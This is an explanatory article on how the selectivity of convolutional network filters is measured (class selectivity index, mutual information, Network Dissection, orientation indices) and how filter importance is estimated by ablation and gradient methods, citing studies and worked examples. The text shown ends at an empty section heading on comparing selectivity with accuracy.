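# Do selective filters matter more to a neural network? Selectivity, importance and how to test the link

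## What a filter is and how its selectivity is measured

A convolutional neural network is a model that learns to recognise images from labelled examples. It passes each image through a stack of layers, each containing many small pattern detectors called filters. Some filters are selective, responding almost only to one kind of thing, such as beds or Monarch butterflies, while others respond to many different things. Researchers disagree about whether selective filters matter more or less to the network's performance than the others, partly because there are several measures of selectivity. The same filter can score near the maximum on one measure and near zero on another.

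### Filters, layers and units

A filter is a small grid of learned weights. The network slides it across the input, and at each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. The sum is large where the input resembles the pattern in the weights. For each image, a filter's sums form a grid called its feature map, which records where the pattern occurs and how strongly. Filters in later layers take the previous layer's feature maps as input instead of pixels.

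*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes the layout of AlexNet, an early image classifier used in much of this research. Its first layer has 96 filters, each 11 by 11 pixels, which it applies at every fourth pixel. Its fifth and last convolutional layer, conv5, has 256 filters. The next three layers do not use convolution. The first two, fc6 and fc7, have 4,096 neurons each, and the third, the output layer, has one neuron for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. "Unit" commonly means either a filter with its feature map or a single neuron in a layer without convolution.

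After computing a layer's sums, most of these networks apply a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces every negative value with zero, so each unit's output is either zero or positive. A layer's depth is its position in the network. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, found that colours and textures dominate the first two layers of AlexNet, while more detectors of objects and parts appear in conv5. Batch normalization rescales each unit's activations during training so that their average and spread stay similar across batches of examples. Dropout sets a random fraction of units to zero at each training step, which discourages the network from depending on any particular one.

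A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so some units have to represent several. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) build on this idea and contrast polysemantic units with "monosemantic" ones, which respond to one coherent concept.

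### Why people expected selective units to matter

The expectation first came from neuroscience. Recordings from single cells showed that neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to simple stimuli, such as a line at a particular angle, and that neurons in higher areas respond selectively to complex ones. Some researchers proposed "grandmother cells", single neurons that each represent one object or person. Neuroscientists still dispute that proposal, but few doubt that single neurons can be highly selective.

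The same seemed to be true of artificial networks. A researcher can collect the images that activate a unit most strongly and look at what they have in common. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a conv5 unit in an AlexNet trained to recognise places. The images that activate this unit most strongly show beds, so it would seem to help the network recognise bedrooms.

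That reasoning has two gaps. First, knowing what excites a unit does not establish what the network would lose without it. Second, the top images may be a poor sample of the unit's behaviour. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) argue in *Net2Vec* that looking only at extreme responses favours cases that are easy to interpret but not necessarily typical. Closing the second gap requires a number that also reflects the unit's responses to ordinary images.

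### The class selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, took such a number from neuroscience, where similar indices describe the tuning of single cells. They ran the test images through the network, averaged each feature map to one value per image, and then averaged those values within each class. The class selectivity index compares the class with the highest mean to the mean over all the other classes:

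selectivity = (highest class mean − mean of the rest) ÷ (highest class mean + mean of the rest)

With ReLU activations, the index runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 when every class has the same mean activation and 1 when only one class activates the filter. A dead filter, which never activates, counts as 0.

The index does not measure activation magnitude. In an example with three classes, a filter with mean responses of 9, 0.5 and 0.5 has an index of (9 − 0.5) ÷ (9 + 0.5), or 0.89. A second filter, with means of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, responds a tenth as strongly but has the same index, since 0.85 ÷ 0.95 is also 0.89. A third has means of 6, 5 and 4. Its two lower means average 4.5, so its index is only 1.5 ÷ 10.5, or 0.14, even though it sends far more signal to the next layer than the second filter does. Anyone who wants to know whether magnitude matters has to record it separately.

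The index also depends on the number of classes. Suppose a unit responds equally to *k* classes out of *C* and not at all to the others. The formula reduces to (*C* − *k*) ÷ (*C* + *k* − 2). With ten classes, a unit that responds to two of them scores 0.80. With ImageNet's thousand classes, a unit that responds equally to ten of them still scores 0.98, because the nine extra classes hardly raise the average response to the other 999. A unit with a high index on ImageNet may therefore respond to a whole family of classes, or to several unrelated ones.

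Zhou and colleagues compute the index for every class, not only the top one, so each unit has 365 or 1,000 values. When they need one number, they take the largest. They also use class correlation, which is the correlation across images between a unit's activation and the probability that the network assigns to a class. This measure relates the unit to the network's predictions instead of the true labels.

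*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a variant based on all the class means. It divides each mean by their total, so that they add up to one, and computes the entropy of the result, a standard measure of how evenly something is spread. Selectivity is one minus the ratio of this entropy to its maximum. This measure also ignores how strongly a filter responds overall. The three filters above score 0.64, 0.64 and 0.01.

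### Information about the class

Another approach is based on how much a unit's output helps in guessing the class of an image. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) first reduce each output to a few levels (in most of their experiments two, on and off) and then compute two quantities in bits.

Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about the unit's output *T* once one knows the class *Y*, and equally the average reduction in uncertainty about the class once one knows the output:

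I(T; Y) = H(T) − H(T | Y)

where H stands for entropy. Kullback-Leibler selectivity looks for the single class that stands out most. For each class *y* it measures how far the distribution of outputs within that class departs from the distribution over all images, and it keeps the largest value:

max over y of Σ P(t | y) · log₂ [P(t | y) ÷ P(t)], summed over the output levels t

Suppose there are ten equally common classes and a unit is on for every image of one class and off for all others. It is on for a tenth of all images but always on within its own class, so its Kullback-Leibler selectivity is log₂(1 ÷ 0.1), or 3.32 bits. Mutual information is the average of the same quantity over all ten classes. The favoured class has 3.32 bits, but each of the other nine has only log₂(1 ÷ 0.9), or 0.15 bits, because the unit is off for most images anyway. The average is 0.47 bits.

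If the unit switches on for exactly five of the ten classes, it is on half the time, and each class departs from the overall distribution by log₂(1 ÷ 0.5) = 1 bit. Both quantities equal 1 bit, the most that any on/off unit can carry.

| Classes (of ten) for which the unit fires | Class selectivity index | Entropy-based selectivity | Kullback-Leibler selectivity | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
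| One | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.32 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Two | 0.80 | 0.70 | 2.32 bits | 0.72 bits |
| Five | 0.38 | 0.30 | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit |

A narrowly selective unit can therefore carry little information about the class. Identifying one class out of ten takes 3.32 bits, and a unit that fires for only one class supplies 0.47 bits on average, because it is usually inactive and its inactivity rules out only one class. It takes nine such units to identify all ten classes, but only four units that each fire for a suitably chosen five. When a one-class unit does fire, it identifies its class with certainty. The gap between selectivity and mutual information grows with the number of classes. With a thousand equally common classes, a perfect one-class unit has nearly 10 bits of Kullback-Leibler selectivity but about 0.01 bits of mutual information.

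The difference also appears in trained networks. Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalization lowered the class selectivity of feature maps but raised their mutual information with the class. They had already noted that a unit with a little information about every class would score low on their selectivity index.

Both information measures have weaknesses. For ReLU units, Amjad and colleagues set the on/off boundary at zero, so a filter that is active in every image, but ten times as strongly for one class, would score zero on both. They report that dividing activations into finer levels seldom changed the ranking of units much. Single-unit scores also can't measure information that units carry only jointly. Amjad and colleagues point out that two units can each have zero mutual information with the class and still determine it together, for instance when the class depends on whether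 exactly one of the two is on.

### Alignment with concepts and orientations

A filter may respond narrowly to something that is not one of the network's output classes, such as a wheel, a stripe or the colour red. Bau and colleagues designed Network Dissection to find such filters. They assembled Broden, a data set of about 60,000 images with labels for 1,197 concepts, covering scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For most concepts, the labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears.

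The method measures how well each filter outlines a concept. It runs every Broden image through the network and finds the activation level that the filter exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all positions. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the image and marks the regions above that level. It compares these with the labelled regions for each concept by "intersection over union", which is the area that the two share divided by the area that either covers, with both areas totalled over the data set. A filter counts as a detector for a concept when this score exceeds 0.04, and its best-scoring concept becomes its label.

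That cut-off is low, since two regions of equal area score 0.04 when only about 8 percent of each coincides. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even in ResNet, the network with the most detectors in the original study, only a small fraction of units pass it. Bau and colleagues had partly addressed this objection by showing that changing the threshold changed the number of detectors but not the ordering of the networks. They also asked people to check the labels. In conv5, raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels for units that people could interpret, against 91 percent of labels written by humans. In the first layer the figures were 37 and 82 percent, partly because Broden has few suitable low-level concepts. A filter scores badly if Broden lacks the concept it detects, however selective it is.

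In one experiment, they replaced the 256 units of conv5 with 256 random mixtures of the same units, using a rotation that loses no information. A network that undoes the rotation in the next step classifies exactly as well as before, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent. Learning seems to line concepts up with individual units more than chance would, but good classification does not require it.

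Fong and Vedaldi tested how completely a single filter captures a concept. For each Broden concept, they trained a weighted combination of all the filters in a layer and compared it with the best single filter. The combinations did better on average, by up to four times for some colours. As they allowed more conv5 filters, accuracy at detecting whether a concept was present levelled off at around 50 filters for most categories. The best number for outlining a concept was 8 for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Many filters also contributed to several concepts. A concept label on a filter is therefore at best a partial description, because other filters can help represent the same concept and the filter may help represent other concepts.

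Orientation selectivity is the version closest to the original recordings from visual cortex. In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) describe a current way to measure it. They worked with vision transformers, which are not convolutional, but the measure applies to any unit. They show the network striped patterns at 36 angles, with five stripe widths and four shifts of the stripes, and obtain the unit's response at each angle. They subtract the lowest response from all of them, then represent each result as an arrow of that length, pointing at twice the stripe angle. They double the angle because a line turned by 180 degrees is the same line. The index is the length of the arrows' sum divided by the sum of their lengths. It is 1 if the unit responds at only one angle, and 0 if, for example, it responds equally to horizontal and vertical stripes, whose arrows cancel.

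Because the score subtracts the lowest response, a unit that responds with 101 at one angle and 100 at all the others also scores 1. Mohan and colleagues add a test that catches this case. They shuffle the angles many times and count the unit as selective only if its real score beats at least about 95 percent of the shuffled ones. A unit that responds more strongly at just one angle scores 1 in any order, so it fails the test.

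### The criticism by Gale and colleagues

Gale and colleagues produced the most thorough critique of these measures by comparing them on the same units. They ran AlexNet on about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and examined 5,210 units in conv5, fc6 and fc7. For each unit, they computed the class selectivity index and "precision", the share of the 60 images that activate the unit most strongly that belong to one class. Earlier researchers had called any unit with precision above 0.75 an object detector. Of the 2,239 units examined in fc7, 1,487 had a class selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had precision above 0.9.

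One fc6 unit scored well on both measures, with an index of 0.92 and a precision of 0.98. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 showed Monarch butterflies. But the data held 1,241 Monarchs, so those 59 were only 5 percent of them, and 72 Monarchs did not activate the unit. Gale and colleagues then looked for the activation threshold that best separated Monarchs from everything else, and more than 99 percent of the images above it showed something other than a Monarch. By the strictest test, the best unit in the study responded more strongly to 8 percent of the images in its class than to any image from another class. That figure would be 100 percent for a grandmother cell, and the study found no such unit.

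The 99 percent figure reflects both how rare monarchs were and how loosely the unit is tuned. Monarchs made up fewer than two in a thousand of the images, so a unit that responded to only a tenth of the other photographs would still produce some 72,000 false alarms against at most 1,241 hits. The low hit rate at the stricter threshold does not depend on how rare the class is, so it is better evidence that "butterfly detector" is the wrong name.

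Gale and colleagues also constructed cases in which the class selectivity index misleads. A unit that has zero activation for every image except one has an index of 1. A unit that responds strongly to everything, but slightly more to every member of one class than to any other image, has an index of 0.06, although its precision is perfect. The index compares average activations, which is misleading when most activations are zero, as they are for many real units. The fc6 unit with the highest index, 0.93, had a precision of 0.01. They also found that the index for a unit's second-best class was nearly as high as for its best (0.82 against 0.84 on average in fc6), as the arithmetic for a thousand classes predicts. One fc7 unit scored 0.81 for both "maypole" and "chainsaw".

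Network Dissection did little better in their tests. They measured how units it had labelled as bus detectors responded to 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of them from the three bus classes. On average, buses activated the units more than other images did. The top-scoring unit in GoogLeNet, another image classifier, had a mean activation of 72.5 for buses and 22.8 for other images, yet the 100 images that activated it most included no buses. Some of this discrepancy may come from differences in the data, since Network Dissection scores regions of Broden images, whereas ImageNet gives one label to a whole photograph that may contain other things.

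The criticism is strongest against the label "object detector". Gale and colleagues accept that the butterfly unit responds to *some* feature that is more common in Monarchs than elsewhere, and they grant that how selective a detector must be is a question of terminology. A less prominent result may matter more for the link between selectivity and importance. Across units, the class selectivity index correlated at only 0.38 with precision, and at 0.14 or less with their measures based on hits and false alarms. A study that finds no link between importance and one measure of selectivity therefore leaves the others largely untested.

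### Recent work on scoring what units respond to

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) applies two simple tests to 18 methods for scoring how well a concept describes a unit. The first test randomly deletes half of the correct concept's labels, which makes the concept too specific. The second adds as many false labels as there were true ones, which makes it too general. A sound score should fall in both tests.

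Their example is a unit that activates for pets, shown two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If the score is the share of activating images that fit the description, then "animal" does as well as "pet". If it is the share of fitting images that activate the unit, "dog" does as well as "pet". Intersection over union gives 1 to "pet", 0.67 to "dog" and 0.5 to "animal". (Readers who compare papers should know that Oikarinen and colleagues call the share of activating images "recall", while Gale and colleagues call it "precision".)

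Only five methods passed: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve. On units whose function was already known, such as those in output layers, correlation was the most reliable at ranking the right concepts highest, averaging 0.88 out of 1. Intersection over union, the overlap score used in Network Dissection, averaged 0.81, and the share of top-activating images only 0.67. Network Dissection's score therefore does fairly well, even if one disputes its 0.04 cut-off.

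The difference between a unit's mean activation with and without the concept failed the first check and reached 0.70 on the known units. Oikarinen and colleagues trace most of the failures to concepts present in few images, for which the failing scores barely change when the labels are wrong. They did not test the class selectivity index, whose numerator is this difference in mean activation, but it appears to share the fault when classes are rare. A unit that responds equally to two of a thousand classes and to no others scores 0.998 for either one. This seriously limits the use of such scores for testing whether important filters encode rare concepts.

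*ConceptTracer* (2026) defines a neuron's selectivity for a concept as its saliency for that concept, roughly the strength of the association, divided by its total saliency over all the concepts tested. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) uses the same ratio, and bases saliency on how few neurons in the network carry as much information about the concept. Both papers add significance tests and warn that the score depends on the list of concepts. For example, a neuron with a saliency of 6 for one concept and 2 for each of three others has a selectivity of 0.5 for the first. Removing two of the other concepts from the list raises that to 0.75, even though the neuron hasn't changed.

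### Choosing a measure

| To find out | Use | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one class excites a unit more than the average of the others | Class selectivity index | Leaves out strength; close to 1 for many units when there are many classes |
| How much a unit says about the class on average | Mutual information | Low for a perfect detector of one class |
| Whether a unit sets any one class apart | Kullback-Leibler selectivity | Says nothing about the remaining classes |
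| Whether a unit could serve as a detector | Hit rate and false alarms at a stated threshold | Depends on how common the class is |
| Whether a filter follows a visual concept | Intersection over union, or correlation | Limited to the concepts on the list |
| Whether a filter is tuned to edges or stripes | Orientation index with a shuffle test | Covers one simple feature only |

For a study of importance, the class selectivity index is worth computing because most published comparisons use it, but it should not be the only measure. Mutual information is the obvious measure to add, since the two rank narrow and broad units in opposite orders. A per-class profile, like that of Zhou and colleagues, shows *which* class a unit favours, information that a single maximum omits. The study should also record mean activation, which none of the selectivity scores contains. Comparisons should stay within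 a layer where possible, because selectivity tends to rise with depth and pooling layers confuses the effects of the two.

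## How ablation measures a filter's importance

Researchers measure a filter's importance to a trained network by ablation, which means disabling the filter and recording how much worse the network performs. The drop in performance depends on what replaces the filter's output, how many other filters are disabled at the same time, and which performance measure the researchers use.

### The basic procedure

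1. Run the trained network on held-out images, which it did not see in training, and record its performance.
2. Fix one filter's entire feature map at a constant, usually zero, whatever the image shows.
3. Run the same images again with everything else unchanged.
4. Record the change in performance.
5. Restore the filter and repeat with the next one.

Morcos and colleagues ablated filters by fixing their activations rather than changing their weights. Setting a filter's weights to zero can have a different effect if batch normalization follows. The normalization subtracts the filter's usual average and adds a learned shift, so the filter can still send a constant signal to the next layer. Fixing the activation after the ReLU avoids this.

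Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, measured the importance of all 4,224 convolutional feature maps in VGG-16, an image classifier, by removing them one at a time. They had first trained the network further to recognise 200 species of birds. Their aim was pruning, or permanently removing filters to make a network smaller. Every layer had some of the network's most important maps and some of its least important. Median importance tended to fall with depth, whereas selectivity tends to rise, so pooling the layers could by itself produce a negative correlation between importance and selectivity.

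### What value to put in the filter's place

When a feature map is fixed at zero, the next layer still receives the zeros and computes with them as usual. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two kinds of damage that this can cause. "Deletion" is the loss of the information that the feature map carried about the input, and only this loss reflects what the feature map contributed. "Spoofing" is the harm done by the replacement value, which may make the input look like a different one or may produce a combination of activations that never occurred in training.

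A filter's mean output can be a value that the filter hardly ever produces, so the mean is not necessarily a more neutral choice than zero. Suppose a filter outputs 0 for 90 percent of images and 10 for the rest. Its mean is 1, which it never outputs. Fixing the output at 0 gives the next layer the correct value for 90 percent of images, whereas fixing it at 1 makes every image appear to contain a faint trace of the pattern.

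Morcos and colleagues compared replacing feature maps with zeros and with their means in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They replaced more and more maps, computing the mean separately for every position in a map. The means did significantly more damage, so they used zeros in all their other experiments. They suggest that values a filter rarely outputs are harmful in general. This would explain the result, since ReLU filters often output exactly zero, but they did not test this explanation directly.

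Results from transformers, the networks behind language models, mostly show the opposite. Each component in a transformer adds its output to a running total that all later components take as input, so an unusual value can disturb many of them. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zero ablation was the harsher method, requiring more components to be kept for the network to perform well.

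Li and Janson measured how much of the damage from ablation is spoofing. They gave GPT-2 small, an early language model, sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which it completes with "John". For each component, they searched for the constant that did the least harm when it replaced the component's output. For the median component, this constant caused 11 percent as much damage as zero, 33 percent as much as the mean, and 18 percent as much as a value taken from another, random input. None of these replacements carries information about the current sentence, so the extra damage must come from the replacement value itself. On this task, spoofing accounted for about nine tenths of the typical effect of zero ablation.

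Spoofing partly changed the ranking of components, so it did not inflate every score by the same factor. Li and Janson also replaced each component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names, which disturbs the network less. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from the least harmful constant, 0.83 with the one from the mean, and only 0.59 with the one from zero.

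Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found reassuringly similar results when they replaced units with zeros and with means. They studied five language models on six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. For each task they found the set of units that mattered in at least half of the examples, replaced the whole set by each method, and recorded the fall in accuracy on that task and on the others. The falls under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 for sets of large components and 0.86 or 0.80 for sets of single neurons, depending on how they had chosen the neurons. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar agreement, with three replacement methods giving the same pattern of accuracy drops in a model with 32 billion parameters. Both studies removed groups of units, so the methods may still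 disagree about a single filter, whose effect is smaller and more easily obscured by spoofing.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, removed randomly chosen neurons from three language models and one vision transformer (ViT). They also tried a fourth replacement, the neuron's most common value. With half the neurons gone, accuracy in percent was as follows:

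| Model | Intact | Most common value | Mean | Zero | Values from random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 55.1 | 44.5 | 42.4 | 41.8 | 26.0 to 29.9 |
| Mistral | 60.1 | 51.3 | 49.7 | 48.0 | 17.9 to 27.0 |
| RoBERTa | 73.0 | 52.6 | 51.1 | 48.7 | 16.1 to 24.8 |
| ViT | 80.3 | 47.7 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 39.3 |

In the language models, replacing a neuron's values with values from random inputs did by far the most harm, and the other three methods differed little from one another. But Pochinkov and colleagues studied only neurons in attention layers. Most of these neurons have values spread evenly around zero, so zero, the mean and the most common value nearly coincide. A ReLU filter's mean, however, is above zero unless the filter is dead. These results therefore do not contradict the CIFAR-10 finding, and they are of little help in choosing a value for a convolutional filter.

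*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric reason why real values from other inputs can do so much harm. Suppose the activations of two units, plotted against each other, always fall within a circle of radius 1. One image gives the point (1, 0), measured from the centre, and another gives (0, 1). Combining the first unit's value from the first image with the second unit's value from the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle, even though each value is normal on its own. Grant and colleagues show that this is harmless if later layers respond to the unusual point as they would to a normal one, and misleading if it activates a pathway that the network does not normally use.

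For a ReLU filter, zero is a sensible main choice of replacement value. A careful study would repeat the measurement with the filter's mean activation and report how well the two importance rankings agree within each layer.

### How many units to remove at once

Removing filters one at a time is simple, but it can make a filter look unimportant when others make up for its loss. Other filters may hold copies of the same information, and the rest of the network can also react to the ablation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reports that as a core neuron in a language model is ablated more strongly, neurons that had been inactive or had worked against the model's answer start to support that answer. For one class of prompts, one such neuron's contribution rose from −0.84 in the intact model to 0.03 at the first dose and 2.62 at four times that dose.

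A second ablation can also repair the harm done by the first. Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, account for this by considering every combination of removed units in one layer of a small network. They weight each combination by how well the network still performs, then calculate the probability *p* that a given unit is present. The unit's importance is one minus the entropy of *p* in bits. A unit with *p* = 0.5 makes no difference and scores 0, one with *p* = 0.9 scores 0.53, and one that must always be present scores 1. A unit that must always be absent also scores 1, so *p* is needed to tell the two cases apart. In this network, which predicts the features of animals, interactions among units accounted for only about 5 percent of the total entropy, so single ablations would have been only slightly misleading.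 That may not hold for larger networks, where trying every combination is impossible.

Cumulative ablation is more practical. The researcher removes more and more units in a chosen order, plots accuracy at each step and summarises the result as the area under the curve. If accuracy is 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 after removing none, a third, two thirds and all of the units, the area is 0.65. If accuracy falls faster, to 0.5 after a third and 0.2 after two thirds, with the same start and end points, the area is 0.42.

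When filters are removed in random order, the area describes the network as a whole. Morcos and colleagues trained 192 networks on CIFAR-10 with various settings and found a rank correlation of 0.914 between this area and accuracy on test images. To compare selective and unselective filters, one would instead run the test twice, removing the most selective filters first in one run and the least selective first in the other, and compare both curves with those from random orders.

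Removing more and more units can reveal a network's dependence on them that a small ablation misses. Morcos and colleagues trained small networks with dropout on images with random labels, which the networks could only memorise. Removing units reduced accuracy only slightly up to the fraction that dropout had switched off in training, but beyond that point accuracy fell quickly.

A greedy search removes the unit whose removal does the least harm, measures all the others again, and repeats. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) compared this with an exhaustive search in a layer of 16 filters, where there are 12,870 ways to remove eight. Greedy search did almost as well when it removed only a few filters. In a larger network, measuring again after each step worked clearly better than following the initial ranking, so a filter's importance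 depends on which other filters remain.

A drop in loss after removing a feature map may not mean that the network is better off without it. In their VGG-16 experiment, Molchanov and colleagues (2016) found that removing some maps individually lowered the loss. But when they removed maps in order of their net effect on loss, starting with these apparently harmful ones, accuracy fell faster than when they started with the maps whose removal changed the loss least in either direction.

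Any ablation of a group also needs a control, because removing enough units damages any network. The usual control is a random set of the same size, ideally from the same layers. One random set is not enough, because its effect can be unusually large. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) reports that a few random sets included neurons on which a language model depended heavily, and removing those sets did far more damage than removing the others. Using more sets also allows stronger evidence. With 320 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 321.

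### What to record

Accuracy is easy to understand but changes only when an answer changes. Suppose an ablation lowers the network's probability for the correct class from 0.9 to 0.6. The answer stays correct, so accuracy does not change. The loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, rises from 0.11 to 0.51. Loss is therefore better at detecting the small effect of a single filter, although a few confident errors can dominate its average.

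Overall accuracy can also hide damage to one class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes with 50 validation images each. If an ablation lowers accuracy on one class by 40 percentage points and leaves the others alone, overall accuracy falls by only 0.04 points. Class accuracy shows such damage but is noisier, since each image is worth two points. The largest drop among 1,000 classes will be partly due to chance, so it is safer to use half of each class's images to pick the class and the other half to measure its drop.

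The rank a network gives the correct class shows how far off a wrong answer was. Ordinary accuracy treats a network that ranks the correct class second as just as wrong as one that ranks it four-hundredth. Top-5 accuracy, which Morcos and colleagues used for their ImageNet network, is a coarse measure of rank that counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's first five guesses. It may not fall when an ablation only makes the network confuse similar classes, such as two breeds of dog.

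Some researchers, such as Li and Janson, compare the ablated network's predictions with those of the intact network instead of the correct labels. This shows how much a filter affects the network's behaviour, including its mistakes. Others square the change in loss or take its absolute value, so a helpful filter and an equally harmful one get the same score. That may suit pruning, but a study of whether selective filters help should keep the sign of the change.

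### Cheaper estimates

Ablating every filter takes one full run per filter, so people who prune networks often use quicker estimates. The simplest is the size of a filter's weights. Another is its mean activation. A third uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes when the filter's output changes slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the activation estimates the effect of lowering the output to zero:

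change in loss ≈ −(activation × gradient)

If a unit's activation is 4 and its gradient is −0.05, setting the activation to zero should raise the loss by about 0.2. A single backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, gives the gradients for all the units.

The table shows how closely each estimate's ranking of filters matched the ranking from actual ablation. The figures are rank correlations within layers, averaged over the layers. The first two rows come from Molchanov and colleagues (2016). The others come from Molchanov and colleagues (2019), who used a refined gradient estimate and did not test mean activation.

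| Network and images | Weight size | Mean activation | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, birds | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 0.65 | – | 0.87 |
| VGG-11, ImageNet | 0.60 | – | 0.97 |
| DenseNet-201, ImageNet | 0.74 | – | 0.85 |

The gradient estimate did best in every row, though only barely in AlexNet. Across all layers together, the refined version's correlation with importance was between 0.93 and 0.999 in the last three networks, against 0.30 to 0.81 for weight size. The result depends on where one takes the gradient. In a smaller ResNet, taking it before batch normalization instead of after lowered the correlation from 0.96 to 0.28 for one group of layers. Molchanov and colleagues (2016) also tried a selectivity measure, mutual information with the class. On the bird images, its correlation with importance was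 only 0.28 on average, but 0.61 in the last convolutional layer.

Gradients give a poor estimate of a unit's importance when the unit's effect on the output has levelled off. Suppose the unit's activation *y* is 2 and the network's output is the smaller of *y* and 1. A small change in *y* doesn't change the output, so the gradient and the estimate are both zero. But setting *y* to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

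*Conductance*, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) introduced in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, avoids this problem. It follows the network's output as the input changes gradually from a blank image to the real one, and adds up the part of the change that passes through the unit:

conductance of *y* = ∫ (∂F/∂y) · (dy/dα) dα, from α = 0 to α = 1

Here *F* is the network's score for a class, and α runs from 0 for the blank image to 1 for the real one. In the example above, let *y* rise from 0 to 2 as α increases. The output rises with *y* until *y* reaches 1 and then stays constant, so the conductance is 1, which matches the effect of ablation. A filter's conductance is the sum of the conductances at all positions in its feature map. The conductances in a layer add up to the score for the real image minus the score for the blank one.

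Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on 100 ImageNet images and 100 sentences from film reviews. For each image, they ablated the ten filters with the highest conductance, one at a time, and compared each filter's conductance with the change in the network's output. They did the same for the other estimates and made a similar comparison for the sentences.

| Estimate | Correlation with ablation, images | Correlation with ablation, text |
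|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |

They consider the last row partly an artefact, because removing one filter at a time closely resembles taking a gradient. The two methods may therefore share a weakness, though this doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict single ablations. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that conductance was better than gradient times activation at choosing filters for a new classifier. With only five filters, the classifier's average accuracy was 69 percent using conductance and 57 percent using gradient times activation.

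Removing an average of 3.7 of the network's 5,484 filters, starting with those with the highest conductance, changed its answer for an image. A filter can therefore be decisive for one image and still have little effect on overall accuracy. The weak results for activation suggest that a filter's response to an image is a poor guide to how much the answer depends on it.

Good agreement in one setting does not guarantee it elsewhere. Li and Subramani compared two gradient-based estimates on the same examples in their language models and found an average rank correlation of only 0.36.

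### Are the largest weights the important ones?

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, directly tested whether larger weights are more important. They use "neuron" to mean a single weight, one of the many numbers that make up a filter, so their results do not carry over to whole filters. They used three convolutional networks (LeNet-5, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50) and two sets of photographs.

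Chen and colleagues ranked the weights by size and by how much ablating each one changed accuracy. At most about 25 percent of the weights in the top tenth of one ranking were also in the top tenth of the other. Chance would give 10 percent, so the two rankings are only weakly linked. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking by effect is also unreliable in the larger networks, where removing one weight out of millions changes accuracy by hardly more than noise.

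They then changed a tenth of the weights at a time. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adding a fixed amount to the largest tenth lowered accuracy by 45 points, compared with 6 points for a random tenth. Dividing the largest tenth lowered accuracy by 79 points, compared with 3 points for a random tenth. Adding a fixed amount is the fairer test, because division changes large weights more than small ones.

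In the third experiment, Chen and colleagues set a tenth of the weights to zero and retrained only the rest for 20 epochs (passes through the training data). The two ResNets recovered from losing any tenth except the one with the largest weights, which left them at about chance level on CIFAR-10. When the researchers divided that tenth into narrower bands, the lasting damage was mostly around the top 0.1 percent. They caution that removing the largest weights takes away much of the network's capacity. But the number of weights removed can't be the whole explanation, because the networks recovered from losing just as many smaller ones. The study reports no error estimates, so its exact figures are only indicative.

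Size therefore seems to identify a small group of very important weights, but it is of little use for ranking the rest.

### What ablation cannot show

Ablation measures how much a trained network relies on a filter when everything else is held fixed, but not whether further training could make up for the filter's loss. Molchanov and colleagues (2016) pruned a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet to about half its feature maps. Its top-5 accuracy fell from 89.3 to 77.8 percent, but five more epochs of training raised it to 84.5 percent, recovering more than half of the loss. Testing whether a particular filter is replaceable requires removing it, retraining the network, and comparing the result with a network that lost a random filter and had the same extra training.

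Even if ablation shows that a network relies on its selective filters, it does not show that the network needed to learn selective filters. Training may have happened to produce them, and another network with less selective filters may perform just as well. Testing this requires changing selectivity during training and comparing how well the trained networks perform.

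## Comparing selectivity with overall accuracy

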